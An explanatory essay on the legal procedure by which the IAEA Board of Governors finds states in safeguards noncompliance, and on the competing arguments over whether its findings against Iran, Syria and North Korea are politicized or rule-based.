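# Politicization of IAEA Board of Governors findings on Iran, Syria and North Korea

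## How the IAEA decides that a state has broken its safeguards agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors gather the evidence, but only its Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, can formally find that a state has broken its inspection agreement. The Board usually reports such a finding of noncompliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

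Since 1991 the Board has found seven times that a state broke its safeguards agreement, including twice for Iran. Iran, Syria and North Korea have all called the findings against them political, and some other governments agree at least in part. The United States and the E3 (Britain, France and Germany), who sponsor most of the resolutions on Iran, reply that the Board applied an agreed rule to the evidence. The extent to which an agreed rule exists depends on a few paragraphs of legal text and the practice that has developed around them.

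### What a state signs up to

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state declares what material it holds and where, keeps accounts of it, supplies design information on its nuclear facilities and admits inspectors. The inspectors then check that the declaration is correct and that it is complete, meaning the state has no other material it should have declared.

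A state can break its safeguards agreement in many ways. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists diverting declared material, obstructing inspectors, tampering with their equipment and breaking the reporting rules, among others. Some of these are far more serious than others. Heinonen also points out that the IAEA has the authority to rule on whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement, but not with the NPT as a whole, a distinction often missed in public debate. The Board can therefore find a state in noncompliance even if no one has shown that the state was building a bomb.

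Three further instruments come up repeatedly in the disputed cases:

- A special inspection is one beyond the routine visits, which the IAEA can request when the state's answers and ordinary access have not settled a question. By 2020 the IAEA had carried out only one in a noncompliance case, in Romania, at Romania's own request; North Korea had refused another.
- The Additional Protocol is a voluntary further agreement, based on a 1997 model, that gives inspectors wider information and access, from uranium mines to nuclear waste.
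- Modified Code 3.1 is a clause in the technical arrangements attached to a safeguards agreement. It obliges a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, where the older version let it wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

### Five steps, and the discretion in them

Part of Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out the procedure for dealing with a breach. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) divides this procedure into five steps. Pierre Goldschmidt had run the IAEA's safeguards department, and he wrote with some frustration about how the Board had handled the cases of his time.

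1. The inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the IAEA's international staff, the Secretariat.
2. The Director General transmits the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of noncompliance.
4. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, to the UN Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.

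The Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time.

Reporting noncompliance to the Board has never been automatic, although the Statute, read literally, comes close to requiring that. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who studied every case up to 2015, describes the steps that come first in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015). Inspectors try to clear up discrepancies on the spot, and their department may write to the state. If that fails, the head of the department takes the matter to the Director General, who may call in the state's ambassador or visit its capital, and who decides whether to go to the Board. Trivial infractions never get that far, even though the Statute covers "any" noncompliance.

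The Secretariat also chooses how to word the reports that do reach the Board. Until 2003 it assumed that it had to call any breach it reported "non-compliance". During the first Iran investigation it took legal advice, concluded that it did not have to, and has avoided the word since. In its reports on Iran and Libya it described a "breach" of the obligation to comply, and in those on South Korea and Egypt it described failures to report. Goldschmidt regards "breach" of the obligation to comply as a synonym for "non-compliance", but Iran argued that the inspectors had never reported any "non-compliance" and that the Board therefore had nothing to act on. Findlay defends the Secretariat's practice because it leaves the judgement with the governments that must answer for it. He seems to be right on the text, since nothing in the Statute or the model agreement obliges the Director General to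 use a particular word.

At the third step, the Board can decline to find that a state has broken its agreement. Goldschmidt would have liked the Board to decline less often, but he accepts that it has no duty to make a finding where it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. The Board made no finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005, and a chairman's summary took the place of a resolution in both cases.

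Lawyers disagree most about the fifth step. Under Article XII.C the Board "shall report" noncompliance to the Security Council. But each state's safeguards agreement follows a model text, INFCIRC/153, and paragraph 19 of that model makes reporting optional. If the Board finds that inspectors cannot confirm that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it "may" report to the Council, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Paragraph 19 also covers cases that Article XII.C might not, since the Board need only find that the inspectors cannot rule out diversion.

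Experts disagree about whether the safeguards agreement or the IAEA Statute governs. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser whose view Findlay sets out, holds that the safeguards agreement does, because it creates the legal relationship with the state. Some states with safeguards agreements do not belong to the IAEA, so the Statute cannot bind them. Those on the other side answer that the Statute binds the Board regardless of what it has signed with a particular state, and that paragraph 19 itself refers back to Article XII.C. John Carlson, a former Australian safeguards official, would apply the Statute to clear breaches and paragraph 19 to unclear ones. The IAEA's legal counsel concluded in November 2003 that reporting was at the Board's discretion, but according to Findlay, nobody showed the Board that opinion.

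Goldschmidt takes the stricter view that the Board does not have to make a finding but must report any it makes. Even on his reading, the Board can delay the report, because the Statute sets no deadline. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, announced that it would settle "the timing and content" of the report later, and reported Iran in February 2006. It can also soften the report by sending it "for information purposes only", as it did with Romania and Libya, both of which had admitted their violations.

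Two other provisions let the Board act without finding that a state has broken its agreement. Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires the IAEA to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. Findlay thinks this provision could be used when suspicion is strong but proof is lacking. The Board cited it alongside Article XII.C against Iran in 2005. Paragraph 18 of the model agreement lets the Board call on a state to take a step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, which the state must then take without delay. The Board used this power to demand the special inspection in North Korea.

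The IAEA can do little by itself to a state that refuses to comply. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the IAEA's members can suspend a persistent offender's privileges. Findlay says the Board has tended to avoid such measures for fear that the state would leave altogether. That leaves the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, issue a statement or do nothing.

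### The missing definition

None of these texts defines noncompliance. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms defines it circularly, as "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement", and has no legal force. Goldschmidt found it hard to believe that the question was still open more than 35 years after the model agreement. He regarded some cases as clear, including failing to declare nuclear material, producing it in secret, obstructing inspectors and starting to build a facility without informing the IAEA. He also proposed that the Board treat any special report by the Director General on a particular state as a report of noncompliance, unless the Director General expressly rules that out.

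By contrast, Australia suggested in 2004, during the South Korean case, that not every breach amounts to noncompliance and that the Board should reserve the term for breaches with possible implications for international peace and security. That test is hard to apply because, as Findlay points out, the size of a breach is a poor guide to its implications. The amounts of nuclear material that North Korea failed to declare were fairly small, as were South Korea's undeclared experiments, but only North Korea's breach was connected to a weapons programme.

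Peter Jenkins, who once represented Britain on the Board, has argued that a precise definition of non-compliance would do harm, because a dangerous case might fall outside it and governments would lose most of their freedom to judge each case individually. Findlay broadly agrees, and doubts that 35 governments could settle on a text. Both are probably right that no definition would remove the need for judgement, but the accused states object to exactly this freedom. The lack of a definition also hurts the Board, because a government that votes for one finding and against another has no common standard by which to show that it was consistent.

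The Board has made few formal findings of non-compliance. Findlay and UNIDIR both list those up to and including Syria's, and the Board made a second finding on Iran in 2025.

| State | The Board's finding | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Resolution, July 1991 | July 1991, after the Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
| Romania | Chair's statement, June 1992 | For information only |
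| North Korea | Resolution, April 1993 | April 1993 |
| Libya | Resolution, March 2004 | For information only |
| Iran | Resolution, September 2005 | February 2006 |
| Syria | Resolution, June 2011 | In the same resolution |
| Iran | Resolution, June 2025 | Left for a later decision |

### Who sits on the Board, and how it votes

The Board has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members: the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the most advanced state in each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference, where every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Twenty of those seats follow fixed regional quotas, including five for Latin America and four each for Africa and Western Europe, and no state can hold one for two consecutive terms. The other two rotate among regions in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Half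 of the elected seats change hands every September. In 2025, the eleven new members were Belgium, Chile, Jordan, Lithuania, Niger, Peru, the Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Saudi Arabia and Togo (IAEA, 2025).

In practice, then, the leading nuclear powers always sit on the Board, while most other states rotate on and off. Governments argued over this before the IAEA existed. The first American draft, from 1955, reserved ten of 16 seats for suppliers of technology and nuclear material. In the IAEA's archives, Mayhew (2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*) found Israel's comment that there was "no major international organisation in existence which follows so tortuous a method". India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The negotiators compromised on 23 seats, and members enlarged the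 Board in 1963 and 1973. A 1999 amendment to enlarge it again has still not entered into force. The VCDNP (2026), the Vienna research centre that published Mayhew's study, counts 12 IAEA members that cannot take a seat because they belong to no regional group.

Each government on the Board has one vote. Despite its seriousness, a noncompliance finding takes only a simple majority of those present and voting, while setting the budget or appointing a Director General takes two-thirds. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, a government that abstains counts as not voting. Two-thirds of the members, or 24, must be present, and a tied proposal fails.

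The Board's vote on Syria on 9 June 2011 best illustrates how abstentions affect the result. The resolution concerned a building in the desert that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the Director General judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor. *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council* (Hibbs 2011) records 17 governments in favour, six against, 11 abstaining and Mongolia absent. Abstentions did not count as votes, so 12 of the 23 votes cast would have been enough. The 17 in favour made up 74 per cent of the votes cast but just under half of the Board. If the abstentions had counted as votes against, the resolution would have failed in a 17–17 tie.

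The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, told reporters that the sponsors had won by "nearly three-to-one", while critics replied that fewer than half the members had supported the finding. Both descriptions were accurate. UNIDIR's statement that the Board reached all its noncompliance conclusions by "an overwhelming majority" is true of Syria only if abstentions are excluded. The finding was still valid. Abstaining governments know the rule, and they know that abstaining makes the sponsors' task easier than voting no would.

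The public seldom sees these decisions being made, because Board meetings are private unless the Board decides otherwise. Members normally vote by show of hands, and the Secretariat sends the summary record to member states, so outsiders depend on diplomats to tell them how each member voted. Research groups then publish lists of the votes, such as Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005), which gives each government's vote on Iran that September.

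### What "politicized" can mean

Findlay notes that support for noncompliance resolutions fell from each disputed case to the next between 1991 and 2011, and takes this as stark evidence that the Board is becoming politicized. He also thinks controversy is inevitable when the decision is made by governments with different interests and allies. If "politicized" means only that governments vote according to those interests and alliances, then every finding is political, even an uncontested one, and the complaint is weak. The accused states usually mean something more specific, though not always the same thing.

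One charge is that somebody distorted the facts. The IAEA has no spies, and UNIDIR acknowledges that finding a hidden facility usually takes intelligence that only governments can supply. In the Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian cases, the first information came from outside the IAEA. Hibbs writes that this makes diplomats in Vienna nervous because the United States went to war in Iraq in 2003 on intelligence about nuclear weapons that contradicted the IAEA's conclusion and turned out to be wrong. Distortion is the most serious of the charges and the easiest to check, provided that inspectors eventually reach the site.

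A finding can also be factually sound but unfair if the Board applies the rule selectively. The accused state may admit most or all of the breach but point to another state that did something similar and went unpunished. Testing that complaint requires comparing cases, which is harder because non-compliance is undefined. Goldschmidt, a critic of Iran's position, called the Board's treatment of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistent and warned that it would create unfortunate precedents.

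The law also leaves Board members room to bargain over when to make a finding, whether to report it at once, and how strongly to word the text. In 2011, by Hibbs's account, the United States was willing to consider a milder text that might have found Syria in noncompliance without reporting it immediately. It dropped the idea after canvassing other delegations, because only one more country would have switched from abstaining to voting yes. Russia, which voted against, accepted that Syria might have done something wrong but objected to reporting it, arguing that a reactor site that no longer existed threatened nobody.

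## The case that the findings apply an agreed rule to evidence

In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, fifteen months after finding for the second time that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran, Russia and China said the decision had no legal basis. The United States and the E3, which had proposed it, said it served "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's duty under the Statute.

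Former officials and researchers also defend the Board's findings as the application of a rule, but they disagree about how far the rule determines those findings. Some think the Board has too much discretion, while others think it needs all the discretion it has.

### The sponsors' argument

The four governments start from the fact that a safeguards agreement is a binding treaty, which a state cannot suspend or rewrite on its own. When they introduced the resolution, they told the Board that safeguards obligations are "not optional", and that the Board's mandate to report a breach is not optional either (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). They said the inspectors had done their job and it was time for the Board to do the same.

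They also argue that inspection loses its value if a state can obstruct it without consequence. In a second statement that week, the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they said no state should be allowed to "stonewall the IAEA". Otherwise a state with something to hide would do best to keep the inspectors out and argue about procedure. James Acton, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a similar point about deterrence in *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009). He considers enforcement the main weakness of the whole system and expects safeguards to deter better if a breach brings a fast response.

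The sponsors take their facts from the Director General's reports. By September 2026 Iran had not let inspectors into any of its declared nuclear facilities since June, and had not told them exactly where its fourth enrichment plant was. The IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, which is the condition paragraph 19 of the model agreement sets for a report to the Security Council. Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that the four governments added in November that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that no technical reason kept inspectors away.

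Iran responds that American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025 made safe access to the damaged sites impossible. The strikes may explain some of what followed, but the Board made its 2025 finding just before them, based on questions Iran had left open for more than six years. The sponsors also suggest that a state can resolve a finding against it by cooperating. At the same September meeting, Britain congratulated Syria for helping inspectors with fifteen-year-old questions (UK Government, *Syria*, 2026). The four governments told Iran that it too could choose "a different path", apparently with Syria in mind.

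The timing weakens the sponsors' argument. They call the report to the Security Council mandatory, yet by their own account the Board put it off at five meetings in a row, from June 2025 to June 2026. They describe this as patience, but in a June 2026 speech published by the UK Government, they told the Board that the substance of the report was "in Iran's hands". A duty used in this way is hard to distinguish from a bargaining tactic. The sponsors can fairly reply that the Statute sets no deadline and that Iran gained from every delay, but they cannot also say that the law alone decided when the Board would act.

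### Whether the Board has a duty to report

Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, made the strictest version of the legal claim in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009). He was writing just after the IAEA had reported that Iran gave it design information too late on two projects, an enrichment plant at Fordow and a planned reactor at Darkhovin. He considered both delays new breaches, and pointed out that under Article XII.C the Board "shall", rather than "may", report noncompliance.

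Ford admitted that a new report would have little practical use, since the Security Council had already passed several resolutions on Iran. But he argued that the IAEA could not hold Iran to every rule while ignoring one of its own. He thought the Board had put the IAEA in noncompliance with its own Statute by waiting until 2006 to report Iran's earlier breaches. He dismissed the argument that the Statute sets no deadline, because the diplomats who made it seemed to want no report at all. He expected that the Board would not report the new breaches.

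Ford also argued that the Board need not make a finding, because whether a state has broken its agreement is a factual question for the inspectors. The wording of Article XII.C counts against this. It requires the Board to call on the state to remedy any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", where "it" is the Board. The next sentence requires the Board to report "the non-compliance", which most naturally means the noncompliance it has found. Goldschmidt's reading, under which the Board may decline to make a finding but must report one it has made, fits both sentences better than Ford's, though the "may" in paragraph 19 remains a difficulty for it.

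If Goldschmidt is right, the Board had to report Iran to the Security Council once it had found Iran in noncompliance, but nothing in Article XII.C obliged it to make that finding. The duty to report is therefore a good defence of the Board's September 2026 vote to report Iran, but the sponsors of the June 2025 finding have to defend it on its merits.

### Goldschmidt's remedy: consequences fixed in advance

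Goldschmidt agrees with the Board's critics that politics has affected its decisions, but he thinks it has mostly led the Board to spare states that deserved a finding of noncompliance. He wanted the Board to revisit the cases of South Korea and Egypt, find both in noncompliance, commend them for cooperating since, and report them to the Security Council for information only. He thought this would counter the impression that the IAEA applies its Statute selectively.

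For later cases he proposed the default described earlier, under which a special report on a single state counts as a report of noncompliance. He foresaw the objection that the Secretariat would then send fewer special reports and bury breaches in its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, an unpublished survey of all states. He thought the risk low because no Secretariat would want to be caught having played down what later proved to be a secret programme, and because a finding need not harm a cooperative state. His example is Libya, which the Board reported in March 2004. The United States began lifting sanctions the next month, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Security Council.

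His more ambitious proposal concerns what happens after a finding. He wanted the Security Council to adopt two standing resolutions, binding on all states and naming none:

- If a state gave notice that it was leaving the NPT after a noncompliance finding, the notice would count as a threat to international peace and security, and the state would have to give up the material and equipment it had received under safeguards.
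- If a state did not cooperate fully after a finding, it would have to suspend uranium enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel and other sensitive work until it did.

The proposal is attractive because governments would settle the penalty before they knew which country would face it. The Security Council would not have to bargain over each case, and an accused state could not say that its enemies had designed the punishment for it. But the Board would still decide who was in noncompliance, and its members would know that a finding now carried a heavy penalty. Governments that will vote for a finding because they expect little to come of it might well stop doing so, so the proposal would make the Security Council's role somewhat less political but probably make the Board's more so.

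Goldschmidt also gives some evidence that milder pressure works. The annual report for 2000 named five states that had not agreed to provide early design information on new nuclear facilities. A year later all but Iran had agreed, and Iran did so in 2003.

### Whether a state's intentions should count

In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, rejects Goldschmidt's approach as too rigid and develops the test that Australia had suggested in 2004. If every breach counted as noncompliance, he argues, the Board and the Security Council would have time for little else. He reserves the term for breaches with "actual or potential proliferation significance", meaning those that could bear on making nuclear weapons, because the Statute links the reporting of noncompliance to the Security Council's responsibility for peace.

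Carlson would have the Board judge this by asking whether the undeclared work involved fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb), whether the state meant to scale the work up, whether its breaches form a pattern, whether it obstructed inspectors, and how it has behaved in the past.

Carlson would decide on the balance of probabilities, without requiring proof that a weapons programme exists. Inspectors will hardly ever catch a state with a weapon, because a state that is about to be exposed will usually refuse access and then dispute whether refusing is a breach. He notes that the model agreement refers to diversion to weapons or to "purposes unknown". If a state has failed to declare something significant and its purpose is not clearly peaceful, that meets his standard, and the state then has to show that its purpose was peaceful.

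Carlson applied his factors to the seven cases that the Board had decided by 2009:

| State | Diverted material or showed a weapons purpose | Weapons-related work | Made fissile material in secret | Meant to scale up | Obstructed inspectors | Found in noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Yes | Planned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iraq | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
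| Libya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iran | Under investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Egypt | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Carlson's comparison of seven states is probably the best evidence that the Board had been following an unwritten rule. It lists all seven as having secretly produced fissile material, though Egypt's experiments were tiny and separated no plutonium. The five states that the Board found non-compliant differed from the other two in their weapons-related work and their intention to scale up.

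But Carlson drew up the table after the Board had decided, and the test dates from the South Korean and Egyptian cases, so it may match the Board's decisions because it was fitted to them. Some entries are also debatable. Carlson records no obstruction by South Korea, while Goldschmidt notes that South Korea refused to let inspectors visit a laser research centre in 2002 and 2003.

Acton (2009) raises a deeper objection in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*. Almost all nuclear technology can serve either a power programme or a bomb, so the same plant may have an innocent or a guilty purpose. Acton argues that the IAEA attaches importance to a state's intentions, but its inspectors do not and cannot assess them. Discussions of enforcement then become unresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities, which makes decisive action less likely. This is a problem for the claim that the findings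 simply follow the inspectors' evidence, because Carlson's table relies heavily on the intention to scale up, which inspectors cannot measure.

Acton's remedy, in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, was for NPT members to agree at their 2010 review conference that any future noncompliance with safeguards would violate Article III of the treaty, which requires states to accept safeguards. They would also agree to presume that the most serious cases of deliberate noncompliance violated Article II, which forbids making nuclear weapons.

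"Deliberate" also describes intention, but it is much easier to establish whether a state meant to hide something than what it wanted the thing for, because false declarations and attempts at concealment are evidence that inspectors can collect. A finding based on concealment is therefore easier to defend than one based on a state's supposed ambitions. Carlson takes a similar position. He says that when a state has intentionally failed to declare nuclear material, the Board must start by presuming that the purpose was not peaceful.

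### Findlay's defence of discretion

Findlay has more confidence in the Board's judgement than any of the other writers. He found that none of the eight cases he studied followed the procedure set out in the Statute. He concludes that nobody can make the process "machine-like and automatic", and that governments need room for diplomatic and technical solutions that the IAEA's founders did not foresee.

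North Korea's case shows what a fixed threshold might miss. The first gap inspectors found between the country's declaration and their own results was 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams that the IAEA technically counts as a discrepancy. Secretariat staff debated whether to tell the Director General, and told him after Heinonen, then an inspector on the case, argued that the country's evasiveness pointed to more undeclared material.

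This is also why Findlay wants the Secretariat to stay neutral and technical, report what it knows with the necessary caveats, and leave the judgement to the Board.

Governments lobby the Secretariat when they believe that a step it takes will have automatic consequences. Findlay (2016) recounts in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that in 2003 the Bush administration pressed the Secretariat to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, hoping that this would trigger a report to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and preferred to avoid a finding then. Goldschmidt's default would not depend on a particular word, but it would give governments a strong reason to fight over whether the Director General should send a special report at all.

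Findlay's position makes it hard for an outsider to tell good judgement from favouritism. Carlson also wants the Board to use judgement, but says that its discretion "should not be unlimited" and would bind it with guidelines to make its decisions consistent and predictable. Findlay doubts that guidelines would settle the marginal cases, and would rather have the IAEA publish its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, with more detail on each state. Publication would at least let outsiders compare the states the Board pursued with those it left alone. Goldschmidt also wanted the report to name borderline cases.

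### What the defence has to show

The defence of the findings depends on the facts behind them being sound. This is easiest to establish when a state refuses access, because inspectors witness the refusal themselves. It is harder when the Board relied on inference about a place inspectors had not reached or work a state had abandoned years before. In those cases, the test is whether the inference held up when better evidence became available.

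This case also requires that the Board treated similar breaches alike, or had a reason for treating them differently that it could have stated beforehand. Goldschmidt, one of the Board's firmest supporters on Iran, thinks it failed this test with South Korea and Egypt, while Carlson thinks it passed.

Finally, votes should follow the evidence. Carlson concedes that Iran's noncompliance was already clear in 2003, and that the Board held back because it feared Iran would stop cooperating or leave the NPT, and doubted that the Security Council could agree on a response. The delay favoured Iran, and the concerns behind it, though sensible, had nothing to do with whether Iran had broken its agreement. Findlay, however, suggests that support for findings may have fallen partly because the cases grew more technical and the data more ambiguous, in which case some abstentions express honest doubt.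 If so, the governments that abstained should have become more willing to vote yes as the evidence became clearer, whoever their allies were.

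## The case that the findings serve the United States and its allies

Iran's government says the votes against it follow power and alliances. When the Board passed a resolution on Iran in November 2025, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called it illegal and accused the United States and the E3 of exploiting their numerical dominance on the Board and "instrumentalizing the agency" to pressure Iran. Russia, China, Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Zimbabwe joined Iran in a statement of protest the same day, according to The Caspian Post's *Iran and Seven Other Countries Release Joint Statement at IAEA* (2025).

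Most of these governments have their own disputes with the United States, so their agreement is weak evidence that Iran is right. But a few independent lawyers have also criticised the handling of Iran, on narrower and more careful grounds.

### The missing word

Iran's oldest legal argument dates from 2006, when the Board first reported Iran to the Security Council. That September the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Reza Aghazadeh, told the IAEA's General Conference that the decision had no legal basis. In a letter the next year, Iran's ambassador said this was because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance".

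Goldschmidt counters that the Director General did not use the word "noncompliance" in his February 2004 report on Libya either, yet the Board found Libya in noncompliance the following month. The Director General had also written in his November 2003 report on Iran that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities.

Libya is an imperfect precedent, because it had confessed and did not want to contest the finding. Goldschmidt also complained that the IAEA's lawyers had never formally rebutted Iran's claim, which allowed the confusion to spread. But Iran's argument was never strong, because it objected to the inspectors' wording when it needed to show that they had the facts wrong.

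### Joyner's critique

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes a better case in *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* (2016). He accepts that Iran broke its safeguards agreement before 2003 by failing to declare nuclear material and its experiments with that material, but he objects to how the IAEA treated Iran afterwards.

Iran remedied the breach between 2003 and 2008, according to Joyner. In February 2008 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that all declared nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Joyner also takes the report to mean that Iran had resolved all the IAEA's earlier concerns about nuclear material and related facilities. He concludes that Iran complied fully from then until its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

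The IAEA found no undeclared nuclear material in Iran during those seven years, but it declined to conclude that Iran was complying because it could not satisfy itself that no such material existed. Joyner argues that nothing in Iran's safeguards agreement supports this test, which in effect required Iran to prove a negative. He had made the same complaint in 2012, in *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate*, about a formula that the Director General had been repeating and hardening for some six years. He thinks the error did real damage because governments and the Security Council relied on the IAEA's technical judgement.

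The usual reply is that a safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, including any it has hidden. Goldschmidt notes that such agreements allow special inspections to find out whether a state has undeclared activities, and that the Director General asserted this authority in January 1992. This seems right, since a power to inspect undeclared sites would be pointless if the IAEA could only check what a state had declared.

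Joyner still has a point about the consequences of an inconclusive search. The IAEA's right to search does not entitle it to treat that result as a breach. Even when the inspectors' uncertainty is enough for a report under paragraph 19, it does not establish that the state broke its agreement.

However, his critique does little to weaken the Board's two formal findings on Iran. Iran was still making the repairs he describes when the Board made the first in September 2005. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the second, in June 2025, concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Inspectors therefore had the kind of physical evidence he says they lacked between 2008 and 2015. The critique applies mainly to the years between the two findings, when the Board made no new finding but Iran remained under UN sanctions.

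Joyner also questions the Security Council's response to the Board's first report, a 2006 order that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Joyner doubts that the Council could validly override it. He concedes that Iran was, at least on the face of it, not complying with the order. Article 103 of the UN Charter poses a difficulty for his argument because it gives Charter obligations precedence over those in other treaties.

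He also concludes that Iran never broke the NPT's ban on making nuclear weapons, because its weapons research did not go beyond feasibility studies and some technical preparation. Even if he is right, the Board's findings still hold, because they concern only the safeguards agreement.

### Adversaries and friends

The list of states that the Board has found in noncompliance lends some support to the charge of bias. Five of the six were adversaries of the United States, although Libya was reconciling with Washington by the time of its finding. The sixth, Romania, had itself requested the inspection. The Board made no such finding against South Korea, an American ally, or Egypt, a close partner, although both had failed to declare nuclear work. Goldschmidt believes that political considerations played a dominant role in the decision on South Korea.

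The pattern could also arise without bias. A government that fears the United States has more reason to want a bomb than one under American protection, so an impartial Board would probably find more breaches among America's adversaries too. Goldschmidt himself says that inspectors saw no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment in South Korea or Egypt. Six findings of noncompliance and two cases without one are too few for a count to show whether bias explains the pattern.

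A subtler version of the complaint concerns which cases reach the Board. The governments whose intelligence leads inspectors to hidden sites have little reason to inform on their friends. The two cases involving friendly states, South Korea and Egypt, are suggestive because neither began with a foreign tip. South Korea reported its own experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA noticed signs of Egypt's experiments in published documents. Even a Board that judged every case fairly would produce a lopsided record if intelligence agencies chose most of the cases. Wider use of the Additional Protocol would help, because it makes inspectors less dependent on tips.

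The claim that the four governments dominate the Board numerically is weaker, because they have only four of its 35 votes. According to the UK Government, thirteen others, including Argentina, Chile, Japan and Peru, co-sponsored the September 2026 resolution. The 23 votes in favour were a majority of the whole Board. Many of those governments are American allies, but allies can also vote in favour because they find the evidence convincing.

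### The comparison with Israel

Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Iran's UN envoy accused Western governments of "blatant double standards" for staying silent about American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The broader complaint compares Iran's treatment with Israel's. Iran, which joined the NPT and is not known to have built a weapon, has faced two noncompliance findings, while Israel, which never joined and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has faced none.

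Israel is a member of the IAEA but not a party to the NPT, and its safeguards agreement covers only specified items and facilities. The Board cannot find that Israel broke a duty to declare all its nuclear material, because Israel never accepted that duty. Iran's obligations come from its own agreement with the IAEA and do not depend on what its neighbours have signed.

The UN Charter's rules on the use of force bind Israel like every other UN member, regardless of the NPT. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel has not done so. In a joint statement to the Board on 9 September 2026, China, Iran and Russia invoked past Security Council and IAEA General Conference resolutions on such attacks (Iranian Foreign Ministry, *China Iran and Russia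 Joint Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

The Board could, in principle, respond to strikes on inspected sites by notifying the Security Council under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which does not require a noncompliance finding. That would achieve little, since the Council already knows about the strikes and the United States can veto any response. The unfairness that Iran complains of is real, but most of it comes from a treaty that binds only the states that join it, and the Board cannot remedy that by excusing one of those states.

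### Bombed sites and lost inspections

Since June 2025 Iran has mainly argued that its attackers created the problem they complain about. After the September 2026 vote, its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that they bomb inspected facilities, disrupt verification and "then use that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported both remarks in *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

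In November 2026 Iran, Russia and China said a full return of inspectors would require an end to the attacks and threats, and credible assurances that neither would recur. They added that Iran had authorised every scheduled inspection of its Bushehr power plant that year, which they took as proof of good faith.

The argument has some force. The United States was at war with Iran when it co-sponsored the September resolution, and its forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that same week. The three governments complained that the draft did not mention the attacks. Iran probably also fears that if it tells inspectors where its surviving enriched uranium is, the information will reach the people choosing targets. The E3 are in a different position because they took no part in the strikes, as they told the Board in March (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC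 resolutions in Iran*, 2026).

In a September statement published by the UK Government, the four sponsors accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but say there is now no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out and that inspections could resume at short notice. This only partly addresses Iran's concerns, which include further bombing as well as radiation and rubble.

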